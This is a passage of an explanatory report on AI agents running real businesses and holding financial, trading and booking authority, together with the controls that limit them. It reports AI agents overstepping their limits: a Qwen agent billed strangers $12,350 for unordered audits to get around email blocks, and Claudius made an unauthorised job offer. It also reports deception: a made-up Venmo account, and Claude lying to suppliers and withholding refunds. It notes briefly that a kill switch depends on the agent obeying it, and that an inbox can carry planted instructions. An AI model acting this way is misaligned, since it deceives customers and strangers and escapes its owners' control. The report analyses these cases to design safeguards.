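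An approval limit based on price does little to prevent mistaken orders of cheap items. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Mona repeatedly made similar mistakes. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona also ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

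Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Once an old order fell outside that window, Mona could no longer take it into account. If she is right, the fix is to make the agent check a stock record before ordering, which gives it more information but no more power. Anthropic's inventory list for Claudius was a similar fix, although it dealt with prices.

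By November 2026 the café had the opposite problem. According to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, Mona saw unsold pastries going to waste in the summer and stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was one kind of packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista described groups of office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, asking for food and leaving. Kenh14 was retelling other reporting, so these details are second-hand. The mistake is understandable, because Mona could see the cost of each wasted pastry, but sales figures don't record customers who leave without buying.

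### Prices and discounts

Claudius had full control of prices in the first phase, and this cost the shop more than anything it bought. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become popular with Anthropic's staff, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discount codes and free items. When someone pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense because they were nearly all of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that sold online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

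For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay through Venmo, a mobile payment service, using an account that it had made up. Claudius could not move money out of the shop's real account, but it could still misdirect payments by telling customers where to send them. A payment-link tool reduces this risk because the agent no longer has to supply the account details itself.

In the second phase, Anthropic tried to control prices by having an AI CEO, Seymour Cash, approve decisions. Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused over a hundred. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic concluded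 that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the other.

Procedures worked better. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research each new product's price and delivery time before quoting either, and the quotes became higher and more realistic. Claudius kept its power to set prices.

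### Promises to suppliers and customers

Without the payment interface, Claudius couldn't spend money on its own, but it could still make promises. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and Seymour Cash was enthusiastic. It proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January; the shop would pay him the difference if the price had gone up, and he would pay the shop if it had fallen. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed only $60. But a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans this type of contract, and Cash dropped the plan after another employee mentioned it.

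In the café, Mona made real commitments from the start. It set up contracts for electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread and pastries, and obtained the permits. It did this on behalf of a company. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator. Unlike a single order for gloves, an electricity contract keeps costing money after the principal has dismissed the agent that arranged it, so the remaining months count towards the exposure.

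A contract also depends on the agent being honest with the other party. Republic World reports that in an earlier Andon Labs simulation of a vending business, Claude promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. A real company would have been accountable for the unpaid refunds and the lies.

### Staff

Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. When an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage, starting at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it could not employ people and that $10 was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said the job would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. The offer came to nothing because the employee knew who Claudius was, but a stranger would have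 had no way of telling that Claudius could not hire them.

Luna did have the power to choose staff. It advertised the jobs, held around twenty interviews and picked two full-time workers, though it did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, which protects them and also makes Andon Labs responsible for Luna's decisions about them. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna set the women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. Any legal claim over the pay would presumably be against Andon Labs.

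In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. The article also notes the employment arrangement and quotes the company's promise that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The first dismissal tested both Petersson's description and the company's promise.

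Andon Labs reported the case on 14 August 2026. Luna had written a staff handbook shortly before hiring the worker. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, the handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recorded only six of these. By then the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged training without going further.

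Eventually staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own policies and then judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended ending the employment, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter relying on TIME's reporting, Luna first recommended a formal warning and moved to dismissal only after a manager made clear that the lab wanted this outcome. If that is accurate, Luna's recommendation is weak evidence of what it would have decided alone. Andon Labs did replay the situation on seven leading models, and said that most would have done what Luna did.

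Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Andon Labs, as the employer, could have dismissed them at any time, and Luna could have recommended it, so a lack of authority did not cause the delay. The lab had left it to Luna to raise the matter, and Luna had lost the rule that would have prompted it to do so.

The same worker's conduct also showed how little an agent can enforce. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the worker had the card and bought them anyway. Luna was no more careful about hiring after the dismissal, and quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

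### The lease and the bank account

Andon Labs itself signed the lease for Andon Market. Petersson told USA Today that, apart from the lease, Luna had "full autonomy". At $7,500 a month, the rent comes to $270,000 over the 36-month lease. Luna received $100,000, which would have covered about thirteen months of rent.

The shop's money is running out faster than the rent alone would suggest. Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. That is consistent with the shop's bank balance, which fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, or by about $7,800 a month, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. At Luna's estimated rate of loss, the remaining money would last another seven to ten months, with roughly two years left on the lease. Andon Labs would then have to put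 in more money or find a way out of the lease.

Having people sign the lease does not reduce this exposure, because the tenant owes the rent whatever the agent does. But it does let Andon Labs replace Luna without losing the shop. If the lease depended on Luna, for example because the landlord dealt only with its email address, Andon Labs would have to fix that first.

Luna needs at least some access to the shop's bank account to pay suppliers, and lists the account among its tools, along with purchasing, inventory and sales data. The way the shop takes payment is more unusual. Customers pick up a telephone, tell Luna what they are buying, and pay at an iPad. In June two visitors from the psychiatry department of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty was not authorised to take any form of payment. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna,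 which sent them payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken.

Luna was therefore the only party that could complete a sale. The job doesn't require that much control, and the shop would lose nothing by letting its staff use a card reader too. The café has a milder version of this problem. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona wakes up about every thirty minutes to do its tasks, so it is usually inactive when a customer comes in. The baristas can still serve coffee, which probably keeps the café open.

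Andon Labs also signed the café's lease, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which reported sales of 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in the first two weeks. By the middle of May, the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, leaving less than $5,000. Much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs, so these figures alone did not show that the café was a bad business. Later figures are stronger evidence that it was. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the AI model was at least as much as the café's sales.

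### Full access for 72 hours

Andon Labs' agents had people nearby who owned the accounts and checked the large decisions. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a Bottleneck Labs experiment that removed most of those checks. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models an unlocked Mac mini, a bank account with $300, a Stripe payment account and an email address. It told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours.

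Together they sent 2,797 emails and made no money, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and running the models cost about another $2,800. Most of the agents were asleep more than half the time, and one slept for more than forty hours in a row.

The most active agent, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sold audits of public software projects. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email provider stopped it, then paid for a second email service, which also blocked it. It then noticed that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so it billed strangers a total of $12,350 for fifty audits they had not ordered, at $49 to $599 each. An agent that ran on Grok 4.5 also used invoices to get around its email limit, and billed strangers $81. It had already collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from a public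 forum, and one of them complained on the forum about getting three emails a day.

Bottleneck Labs stopped the two runs and voided every invoice after hearing about the complaints. The $300 accounts kept each agent from spending more than it had, as intended, but they did not limit what an agent could demand from other people. The Qwen agent demanded about forty times its balance. The exposure formula leaves out this kind of harm if it counts only the principal's losses, because the people who might have paid the invoices were strangers.

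The email limits failed because each agent had a second tool that could send email. Two logins that can each place an order create the same problem, but here nobody had thought of an invoicing tool as a way to send email. An owner who wants to limit how many strangers an agent contacts has to limit every tool that can send a message.

Wide access did not make these businesses work either. The agents had everything an online business needs to operate but no customers or reputation, and they attracted eleven genuine visitors across the whole experiment. Other AI-run businesses had advantages that no permission would have provided. Claudius had an office full of potential customers, and Andon Market and the café had street shopfronts and some publicity.

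Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the website of a much more restricted project, a business that an agent called Tally runs and describes in public. A person opened the accounts and gave Tally a prepaid card with $100 on it. Tally has sixty days to earn $10,000, and its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human. Its product is a $39 guide to running an agent the same way, so it would have to sell 257 copies to reach the target. By the end of the second day, the site had drawn 24 visitors and made no sales. It is too early to tell whether Tally will keep following its rules if the target starts to look out of reach.

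Tally's project has a kill switch, a file named STOP that is meant to halt the agent. Tally noted in its log that when it runs in the cloud, the file works only because Tally chooses to obey it. It cannot get around the limits set by its prepaid card and the narrow set of keys it holds. The card limits spending losses to $100, however long the owner takes to notice a problem. The narrow keys matter just as much, because a prepaid card would not have stopped the Qwen agent's invoices.

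### Which failures came from the agent's authority?

One way to sort these failures is by what would have prevented them. If narrower powers would have prevented a failure and still let the business run, the agent had too much authority. If work stopped because nobody present was allowed to act, someone had too little authority. If the agent could have done better with the powers it had, the cause was its judgement or memory.

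| Failure | Main cause | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| $12,431 in invoices to strangers | Too much authority | Letting the agent bill only people who had placed an order |
| Illegal onion contract | Too much authority and poor judgement | A person's approval for any agreement beyond an ordinary sale |
| Sales impossible while Luna was offline | Too little authority for the staff | A card reader that staff could use |
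| $10-an-hour job offer | Poor judgement | A clear statement of what Claudius could offer |
| Tungsten cubes below cost | Poor judgement | A checkout that rejects prices below cost |
| 3,000 gloves for a small café | Poor memory | A stock record to check before each order |
| No fresh food in the café | Poor judgement | Counting customers who leave without buying |
| Months of unrecorded lateness | Poor memory | An automatic record of when staff arrive |

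Most of the rows concern judgement or memory, but how much money Claudius lost also depended on what it was allowed to do. A checkout that refused any price below cost would have greatly reduced the losses from Claudius's generosity, and it is easier to build than an AI with better judgement. It would not have helped with the missed Irn-Bru sale, because Claudius already had the authority to accept $100 for a $15 purchase.

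Having too little authority is rarer in these cases, but it can also lead an agent to do something worse. Mona applied for an alcohol licence in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a person priority. The Qwen agent started sending invoices after it lost its email. When they could not act in the ordinary way, both agents used a power that belonged to someone else or existed for another purpose. Mona could not be given legal standing, and unlimited email for the Qwen agent would have meant more spam. Both agents needed a person they could hand the problem to. Luna had one, and reported the fault to Andon Labs when its checkout tool broke.

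More capable models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a better model doesn't guarantee it. In July, after the dismissal, Luna was running on a different model, Claude Fable 5, when a worker said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had the authority to record this as a breach of its policy but logged it as "no issue".

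## Can an AI invest money it does not hold?

Luna needed some access to Andon Market's bank account because paying a supplier takes money out of it. Buying shares, by contrast, swaps cash for shares within the same account, so an agent can invest without being able to send anything elsewhere. By the withholding test, investing requires the authority to trade but not custody.

### How finance separates trading from custody

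Human advisers have long invested money they do not hold. A client can sign a limited trading authorisation, which lets an adviser place orders in the client's brokerage account but not withdraw from it. The broker or bank holds the assets and carries out the orders, so a client who dismisses the adviser has no money to recover from them.

US law uses the same division. The custody rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), treats it as fraudulent for a registered investment adviser to have custody of clients' money or securities unless a qualified custodian keeps them, normally in a separate account under each client's name. According to Reinhart's *SEC Amends Custody Rules for Registered Investment Advisers*, a law firm's summary, the custodian is generally a bank or broker, and most advisers fall under the rule because they have authority to access client assets, even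 though they never physically hold them. An adviser therefore has custody in law if it can withdraw a client's money, but not if it can only place trades.

The custodian also gives the client a second source of information. When the SEC amended the rule in 2003, it excused advisers from sending their own account statements if the custodian sent statements directly to clients. The same arrangement would help with an AI agent, because the broker's statement would still be correct if the agent lost track of its trades, as Mona did with its orders at the café.

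The rule applies to registered advisers, so it does not cover someone who connects a chatbot to their own brokerage account. A broker or software can still impose the same division.

### Keys that can trade but not withdraw

Crypto exchanges commonly let customers create keys for other programs to use, with separate permissions for reading balances, trading and withdrawing. A customer can give an agent a key that allows reading and trading but not withdrawing. If the agent, or a thief who has copied the key, tries to withdraw money, the exchange rejects the request.

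A wallet's main private key has no such limits, so whoever has it can empty the wallet. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 by mistake instead of a small tip. A trade-only key would have blocked both the mistaken payment and the intended tip, so a bot that has to make small payments needs a limit on their size.

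Some crypto wallets can enforce such limits themselves. This kind of wallet is a small program on a blockchain that controls which signatures are accepted. The owner keeps the main key and registers a temporary one for the agent, often called a session key. This key might let the agent spend up to $200 in total and exchange only two named coins, for 24 hours. The wallet checks every transaction the agent signs against these conditions before any money moves. After 24 hours the key stops working, even if the owner has forgotten about it. This arrangement is similar to a mandate to buy one item below a set price, except that a mistake in the wallet's code could remove the protection, and there may be no company to complain to.

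Limiting which coins the agent can trade matters as much as banning withdrawals. Suppose a thief steals a trade-only key to an account with $10,000 in it. The thief owns 10,000 units of an obscure coin worth one cent each, offers them for sale at $1 each, and uses the stolen key to buy them all. The account now holds $100 worth of coins and the thief has the $10,000, although nobody made a withdrawal from the account. Restricting the key to heavily traded coins or rejecting orders priced far from the market would make this much harder.

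### Knight Capital's faulty orders

Trading authority can also cause large losses without theft. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software, which was ordinary automation and not an AI, mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the eventual loss at more than $460 million.

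Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function, so it switched the function back on there. The function split a customer's order into many smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted the shares and had not retested the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

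In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

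Knight relied on people to watch for problems. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. Stopping the router did not undo the trades, so Knight still had to close the positions.

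Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had used its reviews mostly to list its existing controls and check that they worked, and had given too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Limits that apply before the trade

A pre-trade limit checks each order before it reaches the market and can reject one that is too large, is priced too far from current quotes, or would push the total position over a threshold. Monitoring after the trade can only show people a position that they already hold.

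The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and Knight was the first firm penalised for breaking it. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Brokers must also have controls against orders that appear erroneous, and must have "direct and exclusive" control over all of these checks. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that still set unreasonable thresholds or let an exchange set them without the firm's involvement.

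The rule protects brokers and markets more than it protects customers. A broker's threshold may stop an agent from ordering $5 million of shares for an account that contains $10,000, but the owner needs a separate limit to stop the agent from losing the $10,000.

Suppose an agent manages $100,000, and a control outside the agent sells everything and stops trading for the day if the account falls 2% from its value that morning. A person reviews the account every weekend. In the worst case, the agent reaches the stop on all five trading days:

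*$100,000 × 0.98⁵ = $90,392*

The loss is $9,608, or about 9.6%, slightly below 10% because each day's 2% applies to a smaller amount. This is the exposure formula with a percentage as the daily limit and five days until someone notices. If the stop stayed on until a person lifted it, that would reduce the worst case to 2%. But a portfolio of shares can fall 2% on an ordinary bad day, so the owner would often get false alarms.

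The 9.6% figure also holds only if the control can sell at the stop price. If a company announces bad news overnight, its shares can close at $100 and open the next morning at $70, with no chance to sell at $98. The control can also miss the stop price when an exchange halts trading, when few people want to buy, or when the agent's own selling pushes the price down. The table shows how one such overnight drop changes the week's worst case if the agent has put everything into those shares.

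| What happens during the week | Loss on $100,000 |
|---|---|
| The control sells at the 2% stop on all five days | $9,608 |
| On one day, the shares open 30% lower | $35,434 |
| The same, but the agent has also borrowed $1 for each $1 in the account | $63,105 |

A limit on how much the agent can put into one company helps here. If no company makes up more than 5% of the account, a 30% drop in one company lowers the account's value by at most 1.5%. AI models may need such a limit more than most investors do. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, a Swedish business news article, cites research showing that AI models asked to build investment strategies tend to choose concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies with a lot of media coverage, and do not beat passive indexes.

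### AI traders with real money

The best-known public trial is Alpha Arena, run by the research lab Nof1. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the lab gave leading models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, using only numerical data and without human intervention. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances and reports that the tournament's own website showed worse figures.

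| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to $42,298, a loss of about 30%. Four of the models lost between 42% and 59%. A 2% daily stop would have limited each account's loss to about 29% over the 17 days if the exchange had filled the orders at the stop, but it might also have forced the two winners out of positions that later made money.

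The next season's results were different. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, a new Grok model won in December 2025 with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions. GPT-5.1 came second. The newer models may have been better traders, but each season lasted only two to three weeks, which is too short to separate skill from luck.

### What brokers and regulators allowed in 2026

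By 2026 ordinary customers could run this kind of experiment themselves. Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* (2026) compares five US brokers with live services. Robinhood, Webull and moomoo let customers connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps, where it helps customers build rule-based strategies.

Robinhood's service is close to a limited trading authorisation for software. At its launch in May, the service gave the agent a separate account and let it trade only with money the customer had put there (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools, for tasks such as checking prices and placing or cancelling share orders, none of which withdraws money. According to Finder, Robinhood later added options and crypto but did not let agents transfer, lend or stake crypto (lock it up to earn a return).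 About 200,000 customers had opened such accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, an average of roughly $8,000 each.

Robinhood gives the agent much wider access to information. Its *Agentic Trading overview* says a connected agent can read the balances, positions and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An agent that checks a whole portfolio for risk needs this access, but one that buys $100 of one stock whenever its price drops does not. Once the data reaches the AI provider, that provider's terms apply to it.

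Customers can also tell the agent to trade without asking for approval, and they are responsible for every trade it makes. They can disconnect it with one tap, but they first have to notice a problem. Robinhood warns that such strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

Charles Schwab, a much larger and more traditional broker, allows less. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reports that Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as its clients, sometimes blocking a particular agent 30 to 50 times a week. JPMorgan Chase also keeps outside agents from acting for its retail customers, and Citigroup and Bank of America have similar limits. An agent with a client's password can do everything the client can, including move money, and the broker may not be able to tell the agent from the client. If the agent uses a separate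 connection, the broker can allow trades and refuse transfers. In October Schwab was testing such a connection with a single AI model, and EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that the firm planned to add more models and clients.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, has also asked who would be liable if an outside agent made a mistake. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* notes that Congress is still debating this. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* offers a less charitable explanation for the caution, arguing that older brokers have repeatedly fallen behind on new services because of fear of risk and questions about regulation.

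Regulators have mostly asked questions and issued warnings. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that US lawmakers questioned the SEC about investor protection after Robinhood's launch. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns brokers that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority a user intended. Realtid reports that Sweden's financial regulator does not supervise agents that private investors build for themselves. Investors there who use a licensed automated service get a suitability assessment and a way to complain.

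### Borrowing, short selling and market influence

An agent that does not hold the money can still lose more than the account contains. If it borrows $300,000 to add to the $100,000 in the account, it can buy $400,000 of shares. A 30% fall in their price then costs $120,000, so the owner loses the original $100,000 and owes $20,000.

Short selling can cost even more. The agent sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If it sells 1,000 shares at $100 and the price rises to $250, buying them back costs $150,000 more than the sale brought in. The potential loss has no upper limit because a share price can keep rising.

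A broker can prevent both kinds of loss by restricting the types of trade. An agent that can only buy shares with money already in the account can lose all of that money but no more. Robinhood's early rules allowed only buying shares and selling shares the account already held, which ruled out short selling.

Trades also affect other people. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded by mistake, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

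An agent with $10,000 has almost no influence of this kind, but a million similar agents might. Realtid suggests that agents using the same public data and similar models might make the same decisions at once. It compares this to 2007, when funds whose strategies seemed independent moved together under pressure. This could happen even if every account stayed within its own limits. Daily stops could make it worse, because many accounts would try to sell at once, pushing prices down further and leaving fewer of them able to sell at the stop price.

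Shares usually come with votes, and large fund managers already cast them on behalf of the clients who own the shares. An AI that decided how to cast those votes could influence who runs a company without being able to sell any shares.

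## What does an assistant need to buy and sign for its user?

An assistant that books a trip has to make commitments to several companies in its user's name, whereas a trading agent works inside one account at one broker. Suppose a woman in Chicago asks her assistant to book a three-night trip to a conference in Portland, Oregon, on 10 March. She will pay up to $400 for the flight, $500 for the hotel and $100 for two airport transfers.

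### The powers in one booking

| Step | Power the assistant uses | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the conference dates | Reading her email | She types the dates or forwards one message |
| Log in to the airline | Using her account | The assistant books as a guest, and she may lose her miles |
| Accept the fare rules | Binding her to a contract | She accepts them herself before the airline issues a ticket |
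| Pay | Releasing her money | The assistant fills in the booking and she pays |
| Cancel or change | Ending a contract, perhaps at a cost | She cancels it herself, if she notices a problem in time |

Someone has to accept the fare rules and pay, but in every row the user can do both herself. An assistant with neither power could still compare flights and prepare the bookings, leaving her perhaps ten minutes of work.

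An assistant that can read a user's whole inbox can often get into their other accounts too, because many websites send password-reset links and login codes by email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inbox is also a source of hostile instructions. For example, a fake message from the hotel could tell the assistant to pay a "deposit" on another site. This is a version of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The user can forward the one message with the dates instead of giving the assistant access to the whole inbox.

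An assistant that can cancel bookings can use that power to limit a mistake, but it can also cause one. For tickets bought at least a week before departure, US rules generally require airlines either to allow free cancellation within 24 hours or to hold the fare for that long without payment. After that, a non-refundable fare counts as an irreversible commitment in the exposure formula. If the assistant books with its own email address, the airline will send schedule changes and cancellation links there, even after the user has stopped using the assistant.

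### Using her password or its own identity

The simplest way to give an assistant access is impersonation, where the user hands over her password and the assistant logs in as her. The assistant then has all of her access, including to her saved cards and passport details, until she changes the password.

Some companies keep passwords away from the AI model. Meta says its assistant, Muse, uses passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). That should stop the assistant from revealing a password in a message, but it does not limit what the assistant can do once logged in.

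With delegation, the assistant has its own identity and proof of what it may do for the user. The usual tool is an access token issued under OAuth, a standard that also lets calendar apps read people's calendars. The assistant sends the user to the airline's login page, where she enters her password and sees what the assistant is asking for, such as permission to view trips and make bookings. If she agrees, the airline gives the assistant a token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to each request for the airline to check. The user can cancel the token without changing her password.

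Ordinary tokens are often too broad for this job. They typically permit a type of action, such as making bookings, rather than a specific one, such as booking one flight to Portland for less than $400. Many also work for anyone who copies them, until they expire.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes that third parties be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action. The proposal extends OAuth and a related identity standard, OpenID Connect, with credentials for agents. An airline could then refuse to sell the assistant a $900 ticket the user hadn't authorised, even after verifying who both of them were. Surapani and colleagues also distinguish authentication, which establishes identity, from authorisation, which determines whether an action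 is allowed.

Delegation works only if the airline issues and checks the tokens, whereas impersonation works on almost any site with a login page. An assistant that identifies itself is also easier to block. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Delta and United ban purchases by agents. Companies that build assistants therefore have a commercial reason to prefer impersonation, although it protects their users less.

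### What the user signs in a payment mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, gives much narrower proof for the purchase itself. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying, and the payment mandate covers paying for it. She signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software with no language model, because the protocol treats the assistant as a potential attacker. If the user is there to approve the flight, the purchase goes like this:

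1. The assistant chooses a flight, and the airline returns a signed checkout, a record of what it is selling and at what price.
2. The assistant drafts the two mandates. Each is tied to the checkout by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user, and she signs.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a company that runs a digital wallet. The provider checks it and returns a payment credential.
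5. The assistant gives the airline the credential and the checkout mandate. The airline compares the mandate with the checkout it created, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for that checkout.
6. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

The airline sees the flight and the user's signature. The payment companies see a mandate that identifies the checkout by its fingerprint, so they can match a payment to one booking without needing the itinerary. The card issuer has no separate role in AP2 and sees what the credential provider or card network passes on, unless it is also the credential provider.

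If the user will be asleep or at work, she can sign "open" mandates, which set limits without naming a flight. The mandates also contain the assistant's public key, so the assistant can later sign for a particular flight with its matching private key. The airline and the payment companies then check that purchase against the relevant limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

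| What changes before payment | She signed for one exact flight at $380 | She signed for Portland, Oregon, on 10 March, up to $400 |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to $395 | The airline must reject the old mandate, and she signs again | The assistant can sign for the new fare |
| The fare rises to $410 | The same | The purchase fails the check, and the assistant has to ask her |
| A nonstop flight becomes one with two stops | The same | The purchase goes through unless she ruled out stops |
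| The destination becomes Portland, Maine | The same | The purchase fails the check, but might have passed if she had written only "Portland" |

Ordinary code must be able to check the limits. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact rule for evaluating it. "Within a mile of the venue" could qualify, while "a nice hotel" is too vague and is left to the assistant's judgement.

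An assistant could also approve several purchases with the same open mandate. To prevent this, AP2 forbids it from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last. But this rule depends on the assistant obeying it, and the protocol otherwise treats the assistant as a potential attacker. If a hijacked assistant sent the same $400 mandate to five airlines at once, and no payment company kept count, the user could be charged $2,000.

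*Provable Authority* (2026) describes Lan and colleagues' addition to AP2, which makes each mandate usable only once. The paper also proposes a system that sets aside part of the agent's total limit before issuing a single-use credential. With a $400 total, the second airline's request would then fail because the first had already used the money. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main remaining gaps.

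### What the card networks offer

AP2 was one of several overlapping schemes by late 2026. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe had their own protocol for agent checkouts, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. The three large US card networks had reached different stages:

| Network | What it offers | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Ways for merchants to recognise agents, plus a programme for testing agent payments | More than 140 participants joined the merchant phase in November |
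| Mastercard | Agent Pay verifies that the buyer authorised the agent; Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted | Shopify's Shop Pay uses Agent Pay, but overall volumes are small |
| American Express | Eligible cardholders review and approve each purchase | First integration, in ChatGPT Wallet |

Visa described its November expansion as a chance for merchants and payment companies to test real transactions, so the number of participants does not show how many shops accept agents. An earlier phase in Asia prepared card-issuing banks, and over 100 of them joined across ten markets, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific*.

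All three networks worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November for Pro subscribers in the US. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the assistant gets the real number. AP2 works similarly when the user is present. OpenAI expects to let users pre-approve purchases later, within limits on spending, category or time.

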